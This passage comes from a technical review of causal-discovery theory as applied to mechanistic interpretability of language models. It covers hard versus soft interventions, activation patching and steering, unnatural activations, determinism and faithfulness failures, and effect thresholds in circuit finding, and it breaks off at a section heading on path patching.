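Eberhardt uses a numerical example to show that even a more detailed analysis than independence testing cannot, in general, distinguish the two graphs from single-variable experiments. The example gives each graph probabilities that make the two models produce exactly the same data without intervention and in every experiment on one variable. The models differ only when the experimenter sets both A and C. With C set to 1, the model without the extra arrow gives B a probability of 0.80 of being 1, whatever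 A is. In the model with the arrow, that probability is 0.80 when A is 1 and 0.7775 when A is 0.

Eberhardt proves that, when there may be latent common causes, some graphs on N variables require N hard experiments, including one that randomises all the variables but one. The hardest case is when every pair of variables has a latent common cause. To test for a direct arrow into a variable, the experimenter may then have to randomise every other variable that could carry the influence, without randomising the supposed effect. Each possible effect therefore needs its own experiment. For 144 variables, the worst case rises from 8 experiments when all common causes are measured to at least 144, one of which must randomise 143 variables at once.

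If all the equations are linear, hard interventions on single variables can replace these large experiments, even with latent common causes and without the faithfulness assumption. In the pill example, randomising the pill shows that it changes the pregnancy rate by −0.15 and the number of thrombosis cases by −3. Randomising pregnancy shows that cases rise by 40 per unit of G. The route through pregnancy therefore accounts for −0.15 × 40 = −6, and the remaining +3 is the pill's direct effect. An unmeasured common cause of pregnancy and thrombosis would not alter these numbers, because they come from randomising the pill and pregnancy. Language models are nonlinear, so this subtraction is not valid for them in general.

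### An arrow that only the hidden variables reveal

Eberhardt also constructs models that no hard experiment on the measured variables can separate, however many of them it sets at once. A companion paper, Eberhardt's *Direct Cause*, has a version with simpler numbers. The graphs are the same as before, and every variable is 0 or 1. In the model with the arrow A → B, A has a direct effect on B only when U and C are both 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 then lowers the probability that B is 1 by 0.15 if V is 1, and raises it by 0.10 if V is 0. V is 1 in 40% of cases, so the average effect is

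0.4 × (−0.15) + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0

The effects cancel in passive data too. When A is 1, C has the same probability of being 1 whatever V is, so selecting the cases with A and C equal to 1 leaves the 40–60 mixture of V unchanged. The model without the arrow gives the same distributions in passive data and in every hard experiment on one or two of A, B and C.

An experimenter who could also set U and V would find the arrow. With U, V and C all set to 1, changing A from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that B is 1 from 0.80 to 0.65. By the test for an arrow described earlier, A is therefore not a parent of B when the variables are A, B and C, but becomes one when U and V are added. Eberhardt directs this example at the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which is also relative to a list of variables. Adding a variable in the pill example turned a direct cause into an indirect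 one, whereas adding U and V here makes A a direct cause of B, although neither lies between A and B.

A soft intervention on C can also reveal the arrow. When A and V are both 1, C is 1 with probability 0.80. Raising this to 0.85 makes cases with V = 1 slightly more common among those with A and C equal to 1, and the two effects no longer balance. With Eberhardt's figures, the share of those cases in which B is 1 falls from 80% to about 79.8% if the arrow exists and stays at 80% if it does not. This soft intervention therefore reveals an arrow that no hard intervention can, which supports the view that neither kind is stronger in general. It would be difficult to use, however, because detecting so small a difference would take more than 100,000 such cases and the intervention has to change how C responds to the unmeasured V. Changing C's probability only for cases where A is 0 and V is 1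 would reveal nothing.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often effects cancel. The example violates the faithfulness assumption if that assumption covers experiments as well as passive data. Exact cancellation also has probability zero if the parameters are random. But Eberhardt points out that with limited data, approximate cancellation is enough to hide an arrow. The two models also have deterministic versions, in which the hidden effect can be as large as a change in B from 0 to 1.

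### Hidden variables in a graph of attention heads

A graph over attention heads alone leaves out the MLPs and the residual stream. Leaving out an MLP that only passes one head's influence on to another is not a problem, because the MLP becomes part of the arrow between them. But an MLP that influences two heads is a latent common cause of both. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP adds its output to the stream that all 132 heads in later layers read, so it could be a latent common cause of any pair of them. The prompt also influences every head, so it is another latent common cause if the analyst leaves it out of the data. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the advantage of hard interventions was greatest when latent causes were this common, though the simulations had at most six variables.

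The IOI circuit contains a chain like the one in the education example, from the Induction heads to the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers. If an early MLP influences both the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, an analyst who records only the heads' outputs cannot use independence tests to tell whether the Induction heads also influence the Name Movers directly.

Common causes in a language model are hidden only when the analyst leaves them out of the graph. A researcher can record and set every activation in the model, whereas an economist may have no way to learn who was ill as a child. The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLPs, so a graph that includes all of these has no latent common causes. Adding the 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small to a graph of its attention heads would raise the number of possible arrows from 9,504 to 11,298, without distinguishing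 token positions. This is a modest increase, although it treats each MLP as a single variable.

Cancelling effects are also easier to find in a language model than in a clinical trial. One head might raise another's output on prompts where some MLP is active and lower it on other prompts, so that the average effect is zero and a graph based on averages would omit the arrow between them. In a clinical trial, each patient receives either the treatment or the placebo, so researchers can compare only group averages. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the intervention and measure the effect on that prompt alone, which reveals large effects even when they cancel on average.

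## Is an activation patch a hard or a soft intervention?

A researcher has to know which kind of intervention an experiment performs before applying the theorems to a language model. Replacing a head's output with a saved value cuts the arrows into the head, while adding a vector to the output leaves them in place. Some cases are less clear, including patches from a matched donor prompt, such as the three-name prompt that supplied head 9.9's output in the Mary-and-John example.

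### What replaces the component's equation

In an ordinary run, a component reads an input s from the residual stream and outputs a = f(s). In a donor run, it reads s′ and outputs a′ = f(s′). Each experiment replaces a = f(s) with another equation.

| Experiment | New equation | Kind of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a = 0 | Hard |
| Mean ablation | a = m, an average over many prompts | Hard |
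| Resampling from an independent prompt | a = a′, donor drawn at random | Hard, with an independent random value |
| Patching from a matched donor | a = a′, donor chosen to resemble the current prompt | Cuts the arrows from other components, but the value still varies with the prompt |
| Adding noise | a = f(s) + ε | Soft |
| Adding a steering vector | a = f(s) + βv | Soft |
| Scaling | a = (1 + βα) f(s) | Soft, unless the factor is 0 |
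| Interpolating | a = (1 − λ) f(s) + λa′ | Soft for λ below 1, hard at λ = 1 |
| Affine replacement | a = c + Bk, where k holds the outputs of other units | Soft in the wide sense, with new parents |
| Patching a subspace | a = f(s) − Pf(s) + Pa′, where P picks out the subspace | Hard for the subspace, soft for the whole vector |
| Patching the edge from A to B | B computes g(t − a + a′) instead of g(t) | Cuts one arrow, soft for B |

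In the first four rows, changing an earlier component during the patched run no longer affects a. In the next three, it still does, unless the scaling factor is 0.

The equations for steering and scaling come from *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024). A steering vector v pushes the model towards some behaviour with strength β. Scaling multiplies a component's output by 1 + βα, which keeps the output's direction, or reverses it if the factor is negative. If βα is −1, scaling becomes zero ablation. If βα is −0.99, the component keeps 1% of its output and the intervention is soft, although its effects will usually be almost the same as those of zero ablation.

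Zero ablation cuts the arrows into the component but also holds the component constant. Nothing downstream can covary with it, so the researcher has to compare the ablated runs with ordinary ones. Resampling from an independent prompt comes closest to the randomised experiment in the theorems, because the new value is random and unrelated to the current prompt.

Adding noise to a component is a soft intervention because the component still responds to its inputs. Like the random payment in the income example, the noise is unrelated to the prompt. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) lists added noise among the ablations because researchers use it to disrupt a component, but its equation is that of a soft intervention. A steering vector of fixed strength lacks this random variation, but a researcher could add it by drawing β at random for each run.

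Affine replacement comes from work on making networks smaller. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) deletes some units of a layer and estimates their outputs from the remaining units, for example as 0.2 plus half a neighbour's output. In that example, the estimate still varies with the prompt, but only through the neighbour, which was not previously a parent of the deleted unit. Mascaro and Castelletti would therefore call this a general intervention, while authors who define soft interventions more broadly would call it soft.

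In the last row, t is everything that B reads. This is the single-arrow intervention from the Chinchilla study, and it leaves B's other parents in place.

### Values from a matched prompt

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Both are about a landmark's location, so a patch from one to the other leaves any representation of this shared topic unchanged.

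Suppose the researcher repeats the experiment with many pairs, some about landmarks and others about athletes and their sports, always choosing a donor on the same topic as the prompt. The inserted value then varies with the topic. The patch cuts the arrows from earlier components, but the prompt still influences the value through the choice of donor.

*Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of a transformer that writes mathematical formulas, uses both fixed and input-dependent replacements. Its mean patch is an average over 1,000 equations and is the same for every input. Its resampled patch comes from an operator closely related to the one the model is about to write, so it depends on the current formula. An average can also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a different average for each template.

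In any single run, a matched patch is hard because it fixes the component at a given value. Geiger and colleagues define it this way and call it an interchange intervention. Over a set of prompts, the patch is a rule that computes the component's value from each prompt. De Aguas and Jullum (*Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, 2026) call such a rule a conditional intervention and treat it as a special case of soft intervention.

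This matters when a researcher looks for associations across prompts. In a randomised experiment, anything that covaries with the randomised variable must be one of its effects. With matched donors, two heads that both respond to the topic will covary even if neither influences the other, so this inference would add a false arrow between them.

Matched donors can also distort the size of an effect. An example from de Aguas and Jullum applies to patching too. Let Y = X × R, where R is 1 on half of all prompts and 0 on the others. If the experimenter sets X to 1 regardless of the prompt, Y is 1 half the time. If the rule for choosing donors sets X to 1 only on prompts where R is 1, then Y is 1 in every run where X is 1, and X looks twice as effective as it is. De Aguas and Jullum also show that dependence between the donor and the prompt doesn't distort the effect if the information they share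 doesn't affect how Y responds to X.

Most patching studies avoid the false arrows by comparing each patched run with an unpatched run on the same prompt. The network is deterministic, so a head that the patch cannot reach gives exactly the same output in both runs. Any difference is therefore an effect of the patch, no matter how the researcher chose the donor. But the average effect applies only to the kind of donor used.

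Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how much such a choice can matter. Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer and used affine replacements for the rest. For each test image, Asiaee swapped some of the retained units' values with those from another image, in both versions. The two versions gave the same answer 98.4% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee recommends that researchers state which inputs and interventions their average covers.

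Researchers who patch several components at once and want independent values need a separate random donor prompt for each component. Two values from the same donor are related because both come from the same prompt, even if that prompt is unrelated to the one being patched.

### Hard for a part, soft for the whole

Whether an intervention is hard also depends on what counts as one variable. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removes a single direction w, a vector of length 1, from an activation h:

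h′ = h − α(w·h)w

The product w·h measures how far h extends along w. With α = 1, the altered activation is zero along w for every input, so the intervention is hard for that direction. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The 4 still comes from the component's usual calculation, so the intervention is soft for the vector as a whole. With α = 0.5, the result is (1.5, 4), and the intervention is soft even along w. The study passes the altered activations directly to the output without rerunning the later layers, so it does not test how those layers respond.

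Patching head 9.9 is a hard intervention on that head but a soft one on the residual stream after layer 9, because the stream is a sum and the patch changes only one of its terms. A component in layer 10 receives the donor's contribution from head 9.9 together with everything else that the current prompt put into the stream.

Geiger and colleagues have a theory that covers all these cases. It has three levels, each including the one before:

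- A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant.
- A soft intervention replaces it with any function, including a constant.
- An "interventional" is a rule that turns the old equation into a new one.

In one example, X is a digit from 0 to 9, and Y is true if X is greater than 5. Setting Y to true regardless of X is a hard intervention. Replacing the equation for Y with "Y is true if X is at most 5" is a soft intervention. Reversing the output of the old equation is an interventional, because the new equation depends on the old one. The last two produce the same model when applied once. Applying the soft intervention again changes nothing, while applying the reversal again restores the original model.

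Steering is most naturally described as an interventional, since it adds a vector to whatever the component computes. So is patching an edge into B, because it keeps B's old calculation and changes one of its inputs. In a fixed network, a researcher could also write either as a soft intervention.

The theory singles out the interventionals that behave like hard interventions. When two of these act on different variables, their order does not matter, and when they act on the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier. Geiger and colleagues give the example of fixing one digit of a number. Changing the tens digit of 352 to 8 gives 382. The number still depends on its old equation through its other digits, but a second change to the tens digit replaces the first. If each digit is a separate variable, this is an ordinary hard intervention. Patching one direction of an activation works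 the same way once a rotation has made that direction a separate variable. Adding a steering vector v does not, because adding it twice shifts the activation by 2v instead of replacing the first shift.

A head, a neuron or a direction can each be a variable, but this flexibility does not determine which choice is best. Geiger and colleagues regard the usefulness of a particular way of dividing the model into variables as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

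Researchers do not yet use these terms consistently. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses "parametric interventions" for rules that transform an old equation, whereas Eberhardt and Scheines used "parametric" for soft interventions in general. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee calls setting a neuron to zero a hard intervention and affine replacement a soft one. Asiaee describes patching as replacing a variable's value during one run, but does not classify it as hard or soft.

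In the same paper, hardness alone can't explain why one version of the smaller classifier failed. Each version kept 384 of the 512 units, and each retained unit had a 10% chance of a swap. The affine version agreed with the original 98.9% of the time, while a version labelled "hard pruning", which set the other units to zero, agreed only 10.1% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits. These two results seem to favour soft interventions, but removing units at random also cuts them off from their inputs, and that version agreed 98.8% of the time.

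### Activations that no prompt produces

A common objection to these experiments is that they can put a model into states that no prompt produces, and its behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it normally works. Mean ablation can produce such states, since the average of several natural activations need not resemble any of them.

A small network from Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, makes this concrete. An activation of four numbers feeds three units:

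u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network recognises class A when the sum of the three units is positive. Class A inputs produce the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), for which the units sum to 0.25 and 0.5. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which leave all three units at 0. The average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which also leaves every unit at 0. Replacing a class A activation with this average would therefore stop the network from recognising class A.

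A donor patch avoids this problem for the patched component, because its new output occurred on a real prompt. But the combination of that output with the rest of the network's activations may still be new. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

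The theorems require the patched value to be independent of the prompt, but an independently chosen donor is more likely to supply a value that never occurs alongside the rest of the current activations. A matched donor keeps the shared features consistent, so the resulting state is probably closer to a natural one, but the value is no longer independent of the prompt.

Grant and colleagues also measured how much altered activations differ from natural ones under three existing methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and patching a learned subspace. They used earth mover's distance, the average distance that points in one set must move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the baseline from comparing natural activations with each other. They caution that this does not make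 the methods' conclusions wrong.

Some departures from the model's usual activations are harmless. If the next layer's weights cancel a change completely, it has no effect downstream. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing 3 to 0.5 makes no difference, even if 0.5 never normally occurs alongside the other values. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being made, because a change may leave the final answer intact but still be misleading about what an intermediate layer does.

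To keep patched activations close to natural ones, Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training objective of methods that learn which subspace to patch. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the values the patch is supposed to produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data, training with the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. Subspaces whose patches stayed closer to natural activations also tended to work better on classes outside the training set.

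The remedy does not help with patching a whole head, where there is no subspace to learn. It also penalises harmless and harmful departures alike, and Grant and colleagues say that it reduces the risk of misleading results without eliminating it. Its target is an average, and in their small network the average of class A was a state that no input produces.

A researcher can also check for unnatural activations after patching. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, records each component's mean and spread on ordinary inputs and flags patched values that lie too far from the mean. It labels a flagged patch suspect if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in the model's output, and harmless otherwise. This check can't detect the problem with mean ablation, because the patched value is the mean itself. It can also miss an unnatural combination of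 individually normal values.

### Do soft interventions avoid the problem?

Soft interventions keep a component's connection to its inputs, but they can still push its output far outside the normal range. Grant and colleagues designed their small network to show this. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The sum of the units rises from 0 to 0.5, and the network now recognises class A, as intended. But the whole increase comes from u₃, which is 0 for every natural input of either class. The wiring includes an arrow from the activation to u₃, but the network never uses it to recognise class A on natural inputs.

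The altered activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and an extra context value to the network. The altered activation gives class A when the context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is higher. No natural input gives class C with a context value below 1. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would conclude that the intervention worked as intended.

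Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with the natural change in an activation between a source prompt and a target prompt. In a Qwen model, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change and produced 54% of the reference effect. In a Llama model, they were 26 times as long and produced 82%. Steering by a natural amount did very little. Replacing the activation at the same single layer with the target's natural activation gave less than 2% of the gain from patching all the remaining layers. In these two models, steering, the soft intervention, was effective only at an unnatural size, and replacement with a natural value, the hard intervention, had almost no effect.

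Geiger and colleagues point out that steering can act on parts of an activation that have the same value for every input. Patching such a part from another prompt would change nothing. Steering it may reveal a way to control the model, but not how the model normally computes its answer. Stoehr and colleagues fitted steering vectors to the same task several times and got a different direction each time, which also suggests caution about reading a mechanism from a steering vector.

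Smaller changes stay closer to natural activations, but even a modest change along a straight line can leave the natural range. If natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre. Interpolating between a clean and a donor activation can therefore produce an unnatural state even though both activations are natural.

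*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) avoids this by fitting a curve or surface to natural activations and steering along it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares this approach with steering in a straight line, on a task where the model's predictions should follow a distribution with a particular mean and spread. Straight-line steering produced predictions that fit no such distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to the target.

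## The network's wiring is known, so what is left to recover?

We can look up which components of GPT-2 small feed into which, whereas we have to infer from data whether education affects income. Researchers use "the causal graph of the model" to mean three different things, and whether there is still a graph to discover depends on which one they mean.

### Three graphs of one model

| Graph | Variables | What it depends on | Example in GPT-2 small |
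|---|---|---|---|
| Computation graph | All components | The architecture | 9,504 possible arrows between heads |
| Circuit | Selected components | The trained weights, the task's prompts, the measure of behaviour and a threshold for keeping an arrow | The 26 heads of the IOI circuit |
| High-level algorithm | Quantities that the components may encode | All of the above, and a translation from activations into those quantities | "Find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other" |

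Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define circuits and algorithms as deterministic causal models. Each has an input, a set of hidden variables and a function that computes every hidden variable from the input and earlier variables. Their definition requires a circuit to give the same output as the model on every input of the task, and many graphs meet this requirement. The whole model is a circuit of itself, and so is a graph with a single variable that contains the entire computation. Adding a component that does not affect the output to a circuit produces another circuit. Models can also differ in how they do the same task. Sun and Toneva cite evidence that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share a circuit for IOI, while the Pythia family uses a different one.

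Patching is meant to find the circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes as the internal graph responsible for a specific capability. The effect of a patch depends on the prompts and on how the output is measured, so a component is important only for a particular measure on particular prompts.

### What the layer order settles

Much of the difficulty in ordinary causal discovery is finding out which way the arrows point. Inside a transformer, every arrow points from an earlier computation to a later one, so the directions are already known. For five variables, the known order reduces the number of possible graphs from 29,281 to 1,024, because each of the ten pairs either has an arrow or does not.

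The order also makes the search easier. Shojaie and Chen (2024), in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings*, note that finding a graph from passive data is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the order is known, we only need to regress each variable on all the variables before it and keep those that help predict it. With only a partial order, simple regressions can produce false arrows if variables in the same layer can influence each other. This problem does not arise for heads in GPT-2 small, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot influence each other.

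*High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation* (2013) calls it "quite unrealistic in practice" to know the causal order of the variables, except in special cases. Many methods therefore estimate the order first. *Sparse Additive Model Pruning for Order-Based Causal Structure Learning* (Kanamori, Suzuki and Takagi, 2026) describes the usual two steps. The first estimates an order, and the second draws an arrow from every variable to every later one and then prunes the arrows that the data do not support. In a language model, the known wiring already gives the order, so only the pruning is left.

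In a system with random variation in every variable and no latent common causes, knowing the order of the variables would make experiments unnecessary, because unlimited passive data would identify each variable's parents. A language model has no such random variation, so passive data can fail to identify the parents even when the order is known.

### What determinism takes away

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) uses the chain X → Y → Z to show how determinism causes errors in the PC algorithm, a standard method. The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables, then removes the line between any two that it finds to be independent given the values of other variables.

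Suppose X is a whole number from 1 to 4, Y records whether X is even, and Z depends on Y with some noise. The algorithm makes two mistakes' worth of damage with one bad test:

- Among cases with the same X, Y never varies, so it cannot be associated with Z. The algorithm removes the line between Y and Z, although Y causes Z.
- Among cases with the same Y, X gives no further information about Z. The algorithm removes the line between X and Z, which is correct.

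Z ends up disconnected from both variables, although it depends on both.

In a language model, the prompt's embeddings correspond to X. Fixing them fixes every activation, so any two components are independent given the embeddings. Passive data are unreliable for recovering the graph whether or not the analyst includes the embeddings in it. If they are included, these tests can remove every arrow between heads, and if they are left out, the prompt becomes a latent common cause of all the heads.

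Knowing the order of the variables does not help here. Suppose Y = 2X and Z = 3Y. Then 3Y, 6X and 2X + 2Y all predict Z perfectly, so no regression can determine which variables are Z's parents. *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning nonparametric causal graphs* (2020) states that an order gives a unique minimal graph if the data have the "intersection property", which means that whenever Z is independent of X given Y, and of Y given X, it is also independent of X and Y together. The chain lacks this property because Z meets both conditions but still depends on X and Y together.

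Components are vectors, which is another possible source of error. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives an example with a deterministic relation among a vector's entries. Testing the entries one at a time finds no link between the vector and its effect, but testing the whole vector does. Some methods try to detect deterministic relations and adjust the tests. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), the earlier ones still recover a graph only up to an equivalence class.

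Determinism is one of three common ways the faithfulness assumption can fail. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) discuss the other two, cancellation and XOR, in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*.

When the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancel, the pill and thrombosis are unrelated overall but related among women with the same pregnancy status. A collider produces the same pattern, so the data also fit a graph in which thrombosis causes pregnancy. In a network, the order of computation would rule out that graph, and regressing thrombosis on both earlier variables would reveal both effects.

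XOR is a rule whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent fair coins, the output is independent of each one taken alone, although the two together determine it. The order helps here too, because an analyst can find the dependence by testing the output against one input while controlling for the other. The test must allow for interactions, since a linear regression would give both inputs a coefficient of zero. Randomising one input would not change how often the output is 1, but flipping it on a fixed prompt would flip the output every time.

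So a known order largely deals with cancellation and XOR, provided that the earlier variables vary separately. In an undisturbed network they may not.

### Supplying the missing variation

*Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) concludes that only interventions can identify a deterministic variable's effects, because they break its dependence on its parents. The intervention can be soft. Adding an independent random shift to each component introduces the noise that causal discovery methods normally assume.

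The linear case shows why this works. Let x₁, x₂, … be the outputs of the components (or sites) in order of computation, with one number for each. The researcher uses a single prompt and measures each output as a change from the ordinary run. Let Bᵢⱼ be the direct effect of site j on site i, which is zero unless j comes earlier, and let sᵢ be the random shift added at site i. Then

xᵢ = Bᵢ₁x₁ + Bᵢ₂x₂ + … + sᵢ

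or, for all the sites together, x = Bx + s. Regressing each site on its predecessors recovers B, for the following reasons:

1. The value of each site depends only on its own shift and the shifts at earlier sites.
2. The shifts are independent, so sᵢ is unrelated to every predecessor of site i.
3. In the regression of xᵢ on its predecessors, sᵢ therefore acts as ordinary random error, and the coefficients are the direct effects Bᵢⱼ.
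4. Each predecessor has a shift of its own, so none is an exact function of the others, and only one set of coefficients fits.

This puts into practice the single soft experiment on many targets that Eberhardt and Scheines proposed. *backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) uses the same kind of model for a harder problem, in which the analyst doesn't know the order of the variables or the location and strength of the shifts. It also allows feedback loops and latent common causes, and needs data from at least three settings with different shifts. A researcher who adds the shifts to a network knows the order, locations and strengths, so one setting is enough.

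Determinism helps in this experiment. Suppose the graph contains only heads, not MLPs. With the prompt fixed and no shifts added to the MLPs, their outputs vary only because earlier heads vary. The arrows between heads then include the MLPs' effects, and the MLPs cannot act as latent common causes.

A small network with invented numbers shows the calculation. It has three sites:

x₁ = s₁

x₂ = 2x₁ + s₂

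x₃ = x₁ + 3x₂

The last site needs no shift because nothing comes after it. Without a shift at x₂, x₂ would always be twice x₁, and x₃ = 7x₁ would fit just as well as the true equation. With shifts of 1 or −1 at both earlier sites, four runs are enough. The last column is for a nonlinear version of the network, described below.

| Run | s₁ | s₂ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃, linear | x₃, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
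| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −10 | −1 |

Runs 1 and 2 have the same x₁, but x₂ differs by 2 and x₃ by 6, so the direct effect of x₂ on x₃ is 3. Between runs 2 and 3, x₁ and x₂ both fall by 2 and x₃ falls by 8. The change in x₂ accounts for 6 of this and the change in x₁ for the other 2, so the direct effect of x₁ on x₃ is 1.

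The total effects also follow from B. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) gives the solution of the linear system as x = (I − B)⁻¹s, where I is the identity matrix (the paper writes B transposed). Each entry of (I − B)⁻¹ is the total effect of a shift at one site on another. For x₁ and x₃, it is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The paper notes that this relation does not hold for nonlinear systems in general.

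### Slopes and effects of realistic size

Now suppose that the third site responds to the second only when x₂ is above 2:

x₃ = x₁ + 3 × max(0, x₂ − 2)

On the ordinary run, x₁ and x₂ are both 0. If the shifts are very small, x₂ never gets near 2, and the regression gives direct effects of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. These are the correct slopes of the equation at that prompt, but a researcher could have calculated them exactly from the gradients, without random shifts. Larger shifts do not solve the problem, because linear regression on the four runs in the table gives 0.25 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₂, which are not the slopes at this prompt or at any other point.

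To measure a direct effect of realistic size, the researcher can set one parent to a new value and clamp all the others. If x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ goes from 0 to 4, x₃ rises from 0 to 6. The arrow from x₂ to x₃, which had a slope of zero, therefore has a large effect. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) likens clamping to measuring a "controlled" direct effect, in which the experimenter chooses the values at which to hold the other variables.

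Clamping can miss an arrow when only one donor is tried. Setting x₂ to 2 instead of 4, for example, would have changed nothing. Testing all 9,504 pairs of heads separately also takes one patched run per pair for each prompt and donor, whereas the random shifts apply to every site at once.

| Method | Effect found for x₁ → x₃ | Effect found for x₂ → x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or regression with very small shifts | 1 per unit | 0 per unit |
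| Regression on the four runs | 0.25 per unit | 0.75 per unit |
| Clamp the other parent and set this one to 4 | 4 in total | 6 in total |

### How large must an effect be?

Almost every wire in the computation graph counts as an arrow under the test given earlier, which requires an effect at only one setting of the other variables. GPT-2 rescales the whole stream according to its overall size before each layer of heads, so an earlier head's output would slightly affect a later head even if the later head's weights filtered it out completely. An effect of exactly zero is possible, for instance where rounding removes a tiny change, but training does not particularly encourage it.

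The complete causal graph over the heads is therefore close to the computation graph, so a researcher would learn almost nothing new by recovering it. A circuit adds a judgement about which effects are large enough to matter for a stated task.

Many effects do seem to be small. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs, each with a pair of attention layers, in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. They compared how much the later layer's output varied when they patched the earlier layer with how much it varied when they patched the later layer itself. In many pairs, patching the earlier layer barely changed the later layer's output. But they summarised each output by a single number, its contribution to the difference between the two answer tokens, so a connection that looks weak on this measure could still carry other information.

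Causal discovery also uses a threshold. The condition called "λ-strong faithfulness" requires every dependence the graph implies to produce a correlation stronger than λ. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) estimated how often randomly generated nonlinear systems meet this condition. Among systems with six variables and about one neighbour per variable, only about half met it at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1. In a separate test, they scored every possible graph for 90 five-variable systems. This identified the right equivalence class for 34 systems with 2,500 samples, and for only one more with 8,000.

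An economist needs a threshold because they can't distinguish a weak effect from none with limited data, and more data would allow a lower threshold. In a language model, a researcher can measure the effect of a patch on one prompt almost exactly. More runs will not turn a small effect into zero, so the researcher has to set the threshold based on the purpose of the circuit.

Averages over a task still have to be estimated from a sample, because nobody can test every prompt. Asiaee gives a formula for how many random tests guarantee a given accuracy. For a score between 0 and 1, estimating the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, methods that account for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

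The way behaviour is scored can exclude components before any threshold is applied. One of Asiaee's scores is the share of the clean behaviour that a patch restores, with negative values set to 0. A Negative Name Mover lowers the logit of the correct name, so restoring it would usually score 0, the same as restoring a head that does nothing. A score that kept negative values would distinguish the two heads.

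A threshold for individual arrows can also discard a large combined effect. If a thousand arrows each added 0.003 to the logit difference and their effects summed, they would contribute 3 in total, which is most of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on the IOI task. A threshold of 0.01 would remove all of them.

Published work often leaves such choices and assumptions unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked 10 papers that make causal claims about the insides of models and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to identify the causes. The papers tended instead to offer scores such as circuit faithfulness as causal support, but Lin and Liu argue that this kind of validation doesn't identify the causes. In a second check, two human coders found the same general pattern across 30 papers, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and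 Liu want researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

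## How do circuit-finding methods turn patches into a graph?

A graph of GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 possible arrows if it includes the MLPs and gives each attention head separate query, key and value inputs. Published circuits contain between a few dozen and about a thousand of them. Methods for choosing arrows differ in what they hold fixed during a patch and in how large an effect an arrow must have to be kept.

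### Path patching

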